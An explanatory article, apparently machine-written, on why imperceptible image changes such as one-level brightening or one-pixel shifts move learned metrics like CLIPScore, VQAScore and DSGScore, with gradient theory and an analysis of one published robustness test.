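# How tiny image changes shift learned evaluation metrics, and how such metrics are exploited

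## What image metrics measure and what a "one-pixel change" means

An image metric is a procedure that computes a number from a digital image. Researchers use these numbers to judge compression software, photo restoration and text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, which produce a picture from a written description (the prompt). Older metrics are short, handwritten formulas. Because these formulas agreed poorly with what people see, many newer metrics are learned, meaning that they rely on a trained model, usually a neural network. Learned metrics agree better, but some return a clearly different score after a change too small for a person to see when comparing the two versions.

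A quality metric measures how good an image looks, or how faithful it is to an original. An alignment metric measures how well an image matches its prompt, which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human values. An image can score well on one and badly on the other, such as a flawless photograph of a dog when the prompt asked for two cats.

### How a computer stores an image

A colour image is a grid of pixels. In the usual 8-bit format, each pixel has three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Black is 0, 0, 0 and white is 255, 255, 255. A change of one level, such as from 120 to 121, is about 0.4% of the range.

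An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 196,608 values. A neural network receives only these values, usually after software has resized the image to the network's input size. Its layers then compute other numbers from them, called features. Features in the early layers respond roughly to edges and textures, and those in the later layers to whole objects. Some networks end in a list of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding, that represents the content of the whole image.

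### Alignment metrics

CLIPScore compares two embeddings. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. Training pushed the embeddings of a true pair to point in the same direction and those of mismatched pairs to point apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric for judging captions, and text-to-image researchers later took it over. With **c** for the embedding of the text and **v** for that of the image, the formula is

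$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\ 0)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and most values fell between 0 and about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 only stretches the results over the range from 0 to 1. The version of CLIP they used takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and reduces its 150,528 colour values to an embedding of 512 numbers.

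CLIP has trouble with word order. It can confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse", an example from Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. Their metric, VQAScore, replaces the cosine with a question. It needs a visual question answering (VQA) model, which takes an image and a question and produces an answer in words. The software puts the prompt into a fixed template, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." Before it produces a word, the model computes a probability for every word it could produce next, and VQAScore is the probability of "Yes":

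$$\text{VQAScore}(i, t) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid i,\ q(t))$$

Here *i* is the image, *t* is the prompt and *q(t)* is the question made from the prompt. Two images can both get the answer "yes" and still score 0.60 and 0.95. Any VQA model that exposes its probabilities can be used to compute the score. Lin and colleagues trained CLIP-FlanT5 for this purpose. It joins a language model to an image network from CLIP, so the first stage of the calculation resembles that of CLIPScore. The method is still in use. *DEPICT* (October 2026), an alignment metric, includes VQAScore's original question as one of its parts.

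A single question doesn't show which part of a prompt the image got wrong. *TIFA* (2023) therefore automatically generates multiple-choice questions from the prompt, each with an expected answer, and uses a VQA model to answer them from the image. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that questions in earlier methods often overlapped or combined several details, and that VQA models gave contradictory answers, such as that there is no motorcycle and that the motorcycle is blue.

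Their method, DSG, has a language model break the prompt into its smallest separate facts and write a yes/no question for each one. It also records which questions depend on which. If the answer to "is there a motorcycle?" is no, the software skips the question about its colour. DSGScore is the share of questions that the image passes:

$$\text{DSGScore} = \frac{\text{questions answered "yes"}}{\text{questions in the set}}$$

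With four questions, one changed answer moves the score by 25 points out of 100. If other questions depend on that answer, it also determines whether the model is asked those questions. The best of the three VQA models that Cho and colleagues tried agreed with human raters on only 73.8% of questions, and on just 13.7% of questions about lettering in the image.

### Quality metrics

Full-reference metrics compare an image with an original, for instance a compressed photograph with the file it came from. The simplest of them average the squared differences between colour values. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point to a well-known trouble with this: blurring an image changes that average little, though people notice it at once. Their own metric, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), compares features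 instead. Both images go through the same network, typically one that its makers trained to name the objects in photographs. At every position in a layer, the procedure scales each image's features to unit length, subtracts one set from the other, multiplies the differences by weights, and adds up their squares. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,ij}\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

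In this formula *l* is the layer, *H* and *W* its height and width, *i* and *j* the position, ŷ the scaled features and *w* the weights. A result of zero means that all features with a weight above zero are the same, and a larger number means a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights (1,472 for the VGG network) to the choices people made when asked which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. On their tests, a human judge would match other people's choices 73.9% of the time. Squared pixel differences matched them 63.2% of the time, and the features of three standard networks did so between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time before any fitting. VMAF, a score for compressed video that Netflix developed, is also a full-reference metric.

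The Inception Score and FID rate a whole set of images at once. Both came out of work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, and both use Inception, a network that assigns probabilities to object labels. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, reasoned that a good generated image should get one confident label, while a varied set should cover many labels. Their Inception Score combines the two:

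$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\ \Vert\ p(y)\big)\right)$$

*p(y | x)* is the set of label probabilities for one image, and *p(y)* is their average over the set. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and 𝔼 is the average over all images. The score is 1 if every image gets the same probabilities. It rises as predictions become more confident for each image and more varied across the set, up to a maximum equal to the number of labels.

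Real photographs play no part in that formula. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) addressed the gap with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. The procedure runs a set of real and a set of generated images through Inception, takes the features of a late layer, and computes for each set the mean **m** and the covariance matrix **C**, which records how the features vary together:

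$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mathbf{m} - \mathbf{m}_r \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathbf{C} + \mathbf{C}_r - 2(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{C}_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript *r* marks the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower scores are better. Both papers report scores computed from 50,000 generated images. Changing one of those images will barely move either score, but a slight change to all of them, such as resizing them differently, can shift the statistics of the whole set.

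A no-reference metric takes only an image as input. In outline, it computes *Q(x) = g(f(x))*, where *f* extracts the network's features and *g* converts them to a score, usually after being fitted to human ratings of other images. CLIP-IQA and the Aesthetic Score are two examples. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared both with human ratings of how well images matched their prompts, and found correlations from about zero to 0.195 across eight prompt categories. VQAScore's correlations ranged from 0.339 to 0.701. CLIP-IQA and the Aesthetic Score never receive the prompt, so their low correlations are not a fault.

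### One name for three changes

"One-pixel change" can mean three quite different operations. The one-level change adds 1 to every colour value below 255 and leaves the values at 255 alone:

$$I' = \begin{cases} I + 1 & \text{if } I < 255 \\ I & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, used this change in the best-known test of alignment metrics, and VQAScore moved by as much as 10 points out of 100. They describe the change as "a minimal perturbation of 1 pixel value". It made every pixel one level brighter, except any that were already pure white, rather than altering a single pixel. This brightened the picture by 0.4% of the full range. Zhang and Wan inspected a number of pairs by eye and could not tell the two versions apart.

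The one-pixel shift moves the whole picture sideways by one pixel. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, studied it for full-reference metrics, shifting one image and leaving its reference in place. Each stored colour value moves to its neighbour's position, so along a sharp edge the value at a given position can jump from near 0 to near 255. The shift is hard to see, but not invisible to people looking for it. Ghildyal and Liu showed image pairs to 30 people who knew that some pairs might differ. The participants called pairs with a one-pixel shift identical in 80.7% of responses, compared with 93.3% for pairs that really were identical and 56.0% for pairs with a two-pixel shift. The study also counted rank flips, in which a metric rates one of two distorted images closer to the reference before the shift and the other closer after it.

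A single-pixel edit changes the colour of only one pixel, by any amount. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used an evolutionary search to find the most damaging edit. Each candidate edit consisted of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search generated 400 new candidates per round for up to 100 rounds, keeping those that did most to push the network towards a wrong label. It succeeded on 68.36% of images in a set of 32 by 32 pixel images and on 16.04% of images at 227 by 227. The networks were all classifiers, which label what is in an image, so these figures are not direct evidence about metrics.

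| Change | Colour values altered in a 256 by 256 image | Size of each alteration | How the experimenter picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-level change | up to 196,608 | 1 level | the same rule for every image |
| One-pixel shift | most of them, except in flat areas | the difference between neighbouring pixels | the same rule for every image |
| Single-pixel edit | up to 3 | up to 255 levels | a separate search for each image |

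Which of these changes is smallest depends on how size is measured. The single-pixel edit alters the fewest pixels, while the one-level change has the smallest maximum change to any colour value, and no smaller change is possible in an 8-bit file. The two hardly differ in Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squared changes). In a 256 by 256 image, the one-level change has a length of up to 256√3, about 443, and turning one black pixel white has a length of 255√3, about 442.

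### How to measure sensitivity

Suppose that *J(p, I)* is the score of image *I* for prompt *p*, and that an experimenter applies one fixed change, such as the one-level change, to a set of *N* images. The score change for image number *i* is

$$\Delta_i = \left| J(p_i, I_i) - J(p_i, I'_i) \right|$$

The average sensitivity is the mean of these values over the set, and the largest observed change is their maximum. Neither involves searching for a weak spot. The largest observed change depends on how many images the experimenter tried, because a bigger set has more chances to contain an extreme case.

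The optimised worst case does involve a search. For each image, an algorithm looks for whichever change moves the score most, within a limit called the perturbation budget and written ε:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left| J(p, I + \delta) - J(p, I) \right|$$

The symbol δ stands for the changes to the colour values, and the condition under "max" means that none of them may exceed ε. (Su and colleagues limit the number of altered pixels instead.) Even with a budget of one level, each value can go down, stay the same or go up, so a 256 by 256 image allows up to 3 to the power of 196,608 combinations, a number with more than 93,000 digits. Brightening every value by one level is one of these combinations, so the true maximum for a given image is at least as large as the score change from uniform brightening, and it may be far larger. No search can try every combination,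 so a published optimised worst case is the largest score change that somebody found, and a better search might find a larger one.

Authors use "worst case" for both the largest change they observed and the largest change found by a search, which can lead to mistakes. Zhang and Wan mean the largest score change in their set under a fixed brightening. Researchers who study adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to mislead a network, generally mean the result of a search. A metric's worst case can be small in the first sense and still be large in the second.

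Score changes also have to be judged against how widely a metric's scores spread in practice. Kasaei and colleagues found that CLIPScore values cluster in the middle of their range, while question-based scores cluster near 1. On the 0 to 100 scale that Zhang and Wan use, four image generators had average CLIPScores between 25.76 and 26.39 in one run. (Such low values suggest that these scores are the cosine multiplied by 100, without the factor of 2.5.) The same four generators ranged from 76.26 to 91.18 on VQAScore. A one-point change is therefore larger than the gap between the best and worst generators on CLIPScore, but less than a tenth of that gap on VQAScore.

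### Reporting, selection and training

The oldest use of a metric is to report how well models perform. A researcher generates an image with each model for every prompt in a benchmark, scores the images, and ranks the models by their average scores.

Selection means using a score to choose which output or model to keep. ImageSelect, which Kasaei and colleagues cite, generates several images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest ImageReward, a score from a network trained on human rankings of generated images. Developers choose among versions of a model in the same way. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* introduced FID and used it in its experiments to decide when to stop training.

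When a metric's score becomes the goal of training, the metric is called a reward model. DPOK, for example, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the generator itself so that its images earn a higher ImageReward score. ReNO, another method that Kasaei and colleagues describe, falls somewhere between selection and training. It leaves the generator unchanged but repeatedly adjusts the random noise from which each image starts, following the gradient of several metrics at once.

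Averaging scores over a thousand images for a report largely cancels errors that raise some images' scores and lower others'. Selection and training favour high scores, so they favour images whose errors raise their scores. Training also teaches the generator to produce more of these images.

When Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score in 2016, they warned that optimising it directly would lead models to generate adversarial examples. They recommended it as a rough guide for evaluating models trained by some independent criterion.

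## Theory: why an invisible change can move a score

A learned metric computes its score from a very large number of colour values. When every value changes by one level, each change shifts the score slightly, and these shifts may cancel or add up. Most of the theory comes from research on classifiers, but the basic calculation applies to any score that varies smoothly with the image.

### The gradient estimate

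The gradient of a score is a list of numbers, one for each colour value in the image. Entry *g_i* is the rate at which the score rises when colour value number *i* goes up and all the others stay put. For a small change δ, the score moves by roughly the sum of each entry times the change in its colour value:

$$J(p, I+\delta) - J(p, I) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here *d* is the number of colour values. This first-order Taylor approximation treats the score as a straight line near the image. Backpropagation, the procedure engineers use to train networks, computes all the entries in a single pass.

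Suppose each value can change by at most one level. If every value goes up by 1, the estimated score change is the sum of the gradient entries, in which positive and negative entries cancel. (Values already at 255 drop out.) If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the average estimated change is zero, and its typical size is the Euclidean norm of the gradient, the square root of the summed squares. An optimiser gets a larger change by raising every value whose entry is positive and lowering every value whose entry is negative, so that the absolute sizes of the entries add up. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues, shows that the largest change in a quality metric's score within a budget ε is about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

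A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. Suppose each gradient entry is either plus or minus 0.0001 points per level, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Change to the colour values | Estimated size of the score change | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| +1 everywhere | $\left\lvert \sum g_i \right\rvert$ | 0 to 15.05 points, depending on the signs |
| +1 or −1 at random | $\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$ | 0.039 points (root mean square) |
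| the best choice of +1 or −1 for each value | $\sum \lvert g_i \rvert$ | 15.05 points |

If the entries are all the same size, whatever that size is, the optimised change moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one. This ratio is the square root of 150,528. It is lower when the entries are unequal, falling to about 310 if they follow a bell curve centred on zero and close to 1 if a single colour value dominates the score.

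Uniform brightening can change the score by any amount from zero to the optimised worst case. If 50.5% of the entries in the example were positive and 49.5% negative, brightening would move the score by 0.15 points, about four times the typical random change. A metric that barely moves under random noise may therefore move substantially under brightening, and far more under an optimised change.

### Linearity and the number of inputs

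*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that classifiers mislabel slightly altered images because the networks are too linear. Researchers had first suspected that the networks were too non-linear or had overfitted their training data. In a linear model with *n* weights of average size *m*, changing each colour value by at most ε can move the output by up to ε*mn*, so the effect grows with the number of values even though the limit on each stays the same. Modern networks contain many components that behave almost linearly, because these are easier to train.

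Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method makes the change in the table's last row, multiplied by ε. In one demonstration, it changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph, with an alteration about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. They also showed that random noise rarely produces such a change. One of their networks for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of images altered by the method. Training similar networks on images with random noise left the error rate on altered images at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on images altered by the method cut it to 17.9%.

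The prediction of growth in proportion to *n* was too steep. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that typical weights shrink as the number of inputs rises. Before training, engineers usually give the weights of a neuron with *d* inputs a typical size of 1/√*d*, which keeps signal strength steady from layer to layer. *d* contributions of that size add up to √*d*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for a wide class of untrained networks, almost regardless of their layout.

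To see whether it survives training, they enlarged small images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks for each size. The sum of the absolute gradient entries still grew with √*d*, so it doubled whenever the side of the image doubled, although the larger images contained no new information. Accuracy stayed the same. (CLIP's input size is fixed, so feeding it a larger file does not have this effect.)

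Theorems of this kind don't give the size of a particular metric's gradients, which depends on what the network learned and varies from image to image. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, gradients shrank on the training images as training went on but grew on images held back for testing, so small gradients on training images don't guarantee small gradients on other images. The gradients therefore have to be measured, which requires access to the network's weights. Liu and colleagues measured them for four no-reference quality metrics, with and without training that penalises large gradients. The versions with smaller gradients generally had steadier scores under attack.

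### Random and deliberate changes

The same problem can be studied by measuring how far an image has to move before its label changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary between the two labels is nearly flat, a change in a random direction typically has to be about √*d* times as long as the shortest change that alters the label, where *d* is the number of pixel values in the image. For the photographs they used, that factor is about 400.

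They also analysed attackers who can combine only *m* randomly chosen directions out of *d*, a case between a random change and the shortest effective one. Such an attacker needs a change about √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the shortest one, which is only ten times as long with 1% of the directions. If a score varies linearly, an optimiser confined to 1% of the directions can therefore still achieve about a tenth of the full effect at the same Euclidean length. In the 224 by 224 example, that is some 39 times the effect of a typical random change.

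Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four networks with 1,000 images each. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, in tests that used as few as 1% of the directions. They illustrated the fully random case on a sample image, but their results table does not include it. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) derived the same √*d* scaling for two common kinds of noise in linear classifiers with random weights. Franceschi also found that the bounds predicted the behaviour of deep networks well.

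Brightening shifts an image in one particular direction, which is neither random nor optimised. Photographers, screens and editing software brighten images all the time, so a network may have learned either to ignore the change or to use it, and the √*d* results do not show which.

### Where the straight line fails

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their output has a constant slope within one region of possible images and a different slope in the next. The paper found that an image and its altered copy lie in different regions, whereas the strict version of the explanation requires them to lie in the same one. It also found that the path produced by the fast gradient sign method crosses more regions than a random path does.

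This refutes the strict version, but the estimate may still be a good approximation, because a path can cross many boundaries while the slope changes little at each. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term accounted for most of the vulnerability they measured, with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 levels. Their networks were small classifiers, and a large multimodal model may not be as close to linear.

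For VQAScore, one source of curvature is easy to calculate, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Let *z* be the logarithm of the odds of "Yes". Then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dP}{dz} = P(1-P)$$

The slope is 0.25 at a score of 50 out of 100 and only 0.0099 at a score of 99. Zhang and Wan show two visually identical images that score 43.85 and 33.49, a shift of 0.44 in *z*. The same shift would lower a score of 99 by only about half a point. Since question-based scores cluster near the top of the scale, such a metric can look steady on average even when the scores of the few images in the middle change a lot.

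The linear estimate is inaccurate for larger shifts. Starting from 99, it predicts that raising *z* by 2 adds 1.98 points, which would take the score past 100. The true gain is 0.86. Lowering *z* by 2 reduces the score by 5.95 points, three times the estimate. A saturated score therefore has a small gradient, but a larger change in *z* can still lower it by several points.

CLIPScore has no such curve at the end, but its embedding can be misleadingly steady in another way. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) applied the Taylor expansion to CLIP's image embedding and argued that after an attack, random noise moves an image's embedding less than it did before. The paper calls such images "falsely stable". If that is right, checking whether the output stays steady under a little noise is a poor test of whether a CLIP-based score can be trusted.

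### What resizing and normalisation do to a perturbation

Software usually shrinks a picture before it reaches the network. For example, it might reduce an image of 896 by 896 pixels by replacing each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average. If all 16 values in a block rise by 1 level, the average also rises by 1. But if each value independently goes up or down by 1, most of the changes cancel, and the average typically moves by only a quarter of a level.

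*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano et al., 2025) gives the general rule that averaging *k* values divides the variance of independent noise by *k*. Shrinking an image by a factor *s* with proper smoothing therefore divides the noise energy per pixel by roughly *s*², so going from 384 to 224 pixels a side leaves about 34% of that energy. Resizing that keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest does not reduce the noise. Among all changes of a given Euclidean length, one that adds the same amount to every value shifts an average the most.

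An optimiser that accounts for the averaging can change all 16 values in a block in the same direction, so the averaging doesn't weaken its change either. For the 896-pixel image, the ratio of the optimised change to the typical random change in the example therefore rises from 388 to about 1,552. Testing a metric with random noise on large files makes it look even safer than the same test at the network's own input size.

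The next step is normalisation. CLIP's software puts the colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracts a fixed mean for each colour and divides by a fixed standard deviation. These constants are the same for every image. Adding one level to a colour therefore has the following effect, with μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation:

$$\frac{(x + \tfrac{1}{255}) - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{1}{255\,\sigma}$$

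The offset remains after normalization because CLIP subtracts the same number from the bright version and the original. Subtracting each image's own mean would have removed it. CLIP then divides by standard deviations between 0.26 and 0.28, which makes the offset nearly four times as large, from 0.0039 to about 0.015.

Many other image networks divide by 0.5. Kim and colleagues proved that CLIP's smaller constants raise the upper limit on a network's sensitivity by a factor of 1.91, compared with an otherwise equal network that divides by 0.5. They consider these constants the main reason CLIP networks cope worse with noise than networks trained on labelled photographs. To test this, they fine-tuned networks with different constants to recognise pet breeds, then added noise to the test images. OpenAI's CLIP network classified 70.2% of the noisy images correctly with its usual constants and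 77.3% with a divisor of 0.5.

The constants cannot be the full explanation, though. Two networks trained on labelled photographs got 88.2% and 91.9% of the noisy images right even with CLIP's constants, and switching the constants to 0.5 raised those scores by at most one percentage point. The factor of 1.91 also applies to an upper limit, and a network can learn smaller weights to compensate for larger inputs.

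An offset that reaches the first layer may not change the score. A filter that detects edges by subtracting one side of a patch from the other gives the same result when both sides get brighter by the same amount. Filters whose weights don't sum to zero do respond to brightness, and later layers may amplify or cancel that response.

### Why a shift of one pixel matters

The gradient estimate is of little use for the one-pixel shift, because colours change far too much along sharp edges for a linear approximation. The shift changes the score because of how networks reduce the size of their internal grids.

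A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. If every layer kept the filter's response at every position, moving an object would only move the responses. But many layers have a stride of two or more, which means that they keep only every second position, or fewer. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives the example of a filter that responds only when an object part lies exactly at its centre. With a stride of two, the layer registers the part at an even position and misses it at an odd one, so moving the object by one pixel turns the response on or off.

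A broader filter avoids this. Suppose it responds with 1 at the centre and 0.5 at the positions on either side. If the part is at position 10, the layer keeps the 1 and drops both 0.5s. If the part is at position 11, the layer drops the 1 and keeps the 0.5s at positions 10 and 12. The sum is 1 either way. In general, the samples must be at least twice as frequent as the finest variation in the signal (the sampling theorem). When they are too sparse, fine detail shows up as a false coarse pattern, which is called aliasing.

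Each further stride multiplies the spacing between the positions a network keeps. In InceptionResNetV2, which Azulay and Weiss studied, the deepest layers keep one position in 60 along each axis, so only one in 3,600 shifts is certain to leave the result unchanged. They found that a one-pixel shift changed the output of classifiers that used features from the early layers in fewer than 5% of cases, and that the rate rose with depth.

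Their best-known figure, that a one-pixel change altered the top label in up to 30% of images, comes from the harsher versions of the test. When they shrank the photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by a pixel, the top labels from three networks in one software library changed for 18% to 20% of images. With ordinary crops of full-size photographs, the labels changed for 6% to 7%.

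Vision transformers, which many versions of CLIP use, have few strides of this sort. They first cut the image into non-overlapping patches, and *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this grid as a separate source of aliasing. The original CLIPScore uses a version of CLIP with patches 32 pixels wide. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel moves one column of pixels out of each patch and brings in another from the neighbouring patch.

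Resizing an image from 896 pixels to 224 turns a one-pixel shift into a quarter-pixel shift. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) notes that an earlier design guaranteed the same output for whole-pixel shifts that wrap around at the image's edges, but not for fractional shifts.

Full-reference metrics have a further problem that anti-aliasing cannot completely remove. As Ghildyal and Liu stress, only one of the two images moves, so even if the LPIPS features followed the shift perfectly, they would no longer line up with those of the reference. Some score change is then inevitable, and if it affects two competing images unequally, their ranking can flip.

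### Why yes/no scores jump

TIFA and DSG convert a VQA model's output into discrete answers before they compute a score. For a yes/no question, let *a* be the log-odds of "yes" over "no". The answer is "yes" if *a* is above zero, whether by a little or a lot. An image change that lowers *a* by 0.15 has no effect on the score if *a* was 2, but it flips the answer to "no" if *a* was 0.1.

The gradient of such a score is zero almost everywhere, so the linear estimate predicts no change. This is correct for most images but badly wrong for those near the threshold, where the score can jump. The size of the jump depends on the number of questions and very little on the size of the image change. With two questions, one flipped answer changes the score by 50 points, which is also the largest DSGScore change that Zhang and Wan observed.

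Dependencies between questions can make the jump larger. Suppose a prompt leads to four questions: whether there is a motorcycle, whether it is blue, whether it is parked, and whether there is a tree. If all the answers are "yes" and the first one flips to "no", the image also loses the points for colour and parking, so its score falls from 100 to 25.

Average sensitivity doesn't show this pattern. Suppose a small change flips one of four answers on one image in ten, and no other question depends on that answer. Those images' scores move by 25 points and the rest don't move, so the average sensitivity is 2.5 points. A smooth metric could have the same average with every image's score moving by 2.5 points.

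Choosing between two images by their scores creates a threshold, even when the metric is smooth. If one image scores 80.1 and the other 80.0, a change of 0.2 points in either score can reverse the choice.

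## Tests that brighten every pixel by one level

Theory alone does not determine how much uniform brightening changes a real metric's score. In June 2025, Zhang and Wan measured the effect on three alignment metrics, VQAScore, CLIPScore and DSGScore. Their test only requires scoring the images again after brightening them, with no search and no access to a network's weights.

Zhang and Wan used 1,000 captions as prompts, taken from the validation set of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They generated one image per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3, which they chose because it performed best of the four generators they tried. Every image used the random seed 42, which fixes the noise from which generation starts. They then brightened a copy of each image by one level, adding 1 to every colour value below 255, and scored both versions against the same prompt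 with each metric.

The mean absolute change was 0.44 points for VQAScore, 0.74 for CLIPScore and 3.09 for DSGScore, on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest changes were 10.36, 7.30 and 50.00, respectively.

### The green hot rod

VQAScore changed most on the prompt "A sculpture of a green hot rod on a city sidewalk" (a hot rod is an old car rebuilt for speed). The score fell from 43.85 to 33.49, although the two versions of the image look identical.

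The image's original score was unusually low, in the forties, where the probability curve is steepest. Stable Diffusion 3's images averaged 91.18. The 1,000 changes add up to about 440 points, so at most 44 images can have changed by 10 points or more, and there may have been only one. The largest observed change was 10.36 points, but an optimised change to the same image could move its score further.

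The mean change in VQAScore would probably have been larger with images from a weaker generator than Stable Diffusion 3. The slope of the curve is 0.08 at Stable Diffusion 3's average score, but 0.18 at 76.26, the average for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. This comparison is only a rough guide, because individual scores vary widely around these averages.

### Score changes and the gaps between models

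One way to judge the size of the score changes is to compare them with the gap between the best and worst of the four generators that Zhang and Wan scored with seed 42. Stable Diffusion 3 ranked first and Stable Diffusion 1.5 last on all three metrics, with Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Sigma in between.

| | VQAScore | CLIPScore | DSGScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 91.18 | 26.39 | 93.66 |
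| Worst average | 76.26 | 25.76 | 83.23 |
| Spread | 14.92 | 0.63 | 10.43 |
| Mean change after brightening | 0.44 | 0.74 | 3.09 |
| Mean change as a share of the spread | 3% | 117% | 30% |
| Largest change | 10.36 | 7.30 | 50.00 |
| Largest change as a share of the spread | 69% | 1,159% | 479% |

DSGScore is the least stable of the three metrics in raw points, but CLIPScore is the least stable relative to the gap between the best and worst generators. Brightening an image by one level, a change too small to see, shifts its CLIPScore by more than that gap on average.

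These percentages depend on which generators are compared. Without Stable Diffusion 1.5, the spread shrinks to 4.55 points for VQAScore, 0.61 for CLIPScore and 3.98 for DSGScore, and the percentages rise to 10%, 121% and 78%, respectively. VQAScore's 3% is therefore low largely because one weak generator widens the spread. Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Sigma were only 0.41 points apart on VQAScore, slightly less than the metric's mean change.

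The table also divides a change in single-image scores by a gap between averages of 1,000 images. Averages are much steadier than single scores, so a share of 117% doesn't make a CLIPScore ranking worthless. For decisions about single images, it would be better to compare the change with how much scores vary among different images for the same prompt, which the paper does not report.

### What a jump of 50 points means

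DSGScore's largest change was 50 points. One changed answer can cause this if the prompt has two questions, or if it has four and one of the others depends on that answer. For example, Cho and colleagues turn "an ostrich standing on a couch" into four questions: whether there is an ostrich, whether there is a couch, whether the ostrich is standing, and whether it is on the couch. If an image passes all four and brightening then changes the second answer to "no", the fourth question fails too, because an ostrich can't be on a couch that isn't there. The score drops from 100 to 50. Zhang and Wan don't show the image behind their 50-point change or give the number of questions, so either explanation is possible.

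A yes/no score can also stay the same when the VQA model's output shifts a lot. The hot rod's probability of "Yes" fell by ten percentage points, but a rule that accepts only probabilities above 50% would have rejected both versions.

Most images must have kept exactly the same score while a minority jumped, producing the mean change of 3.09 points. An image's score can change by that little only if it has at least 33 questions. The benchmark that Cho and colleagues built has 8,258 questions for 1,060 prompts, or about eight per prompt, even though some prompts are as long as a paragraph. MSCOCO captions are short and probably lead to fewer questions. Because no image moved by more than 50 points, at least 62 of the 1,000 must have changed. If every jump was 25 points, the number was about 124.

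### Whether the changes add up or cancel

Zhang and Wan report absolute changes, which hide whether brightening raised or lowered each score. The effect on a benchmark average depends on exactly that. With *s* as the sign of each change, the average moves by

$$\bar{J}' - \bar{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad s_i = \pm 1$$

If all signs agree, the VQAScore average moves by the full 0.44 points. If each sign is as random as a coin toss, rises and falls largely cancel, and the typical shift is roughly 0.02 points (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, divided by *N*).

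Calculating the typical shift exactly would require the individual changes, but the published mean and maximum limit its range. The minimum is 0.017, if the hot rod moved by 10.36 points and all other images moved by the same small amount. The maximum is 0.068, if about 42 images moved by 10.36 points and the rest didn't move. The same calculation works for the other two metrics.

| Metric | Shift of the average if signs are random | Shift if all signs agree | Smallest gap between two of the four generators |
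|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| CLIPScore | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| DSGScore | 0.11 to 0.39 | 3.09 | 0.84 |

With random signs, the VQAScore and DSGScore rankings would not change. On CLIPScore, the two lowest generators were only 0.02 points apart and could swap places, but in the same paper a different random seed was enough to swap them.

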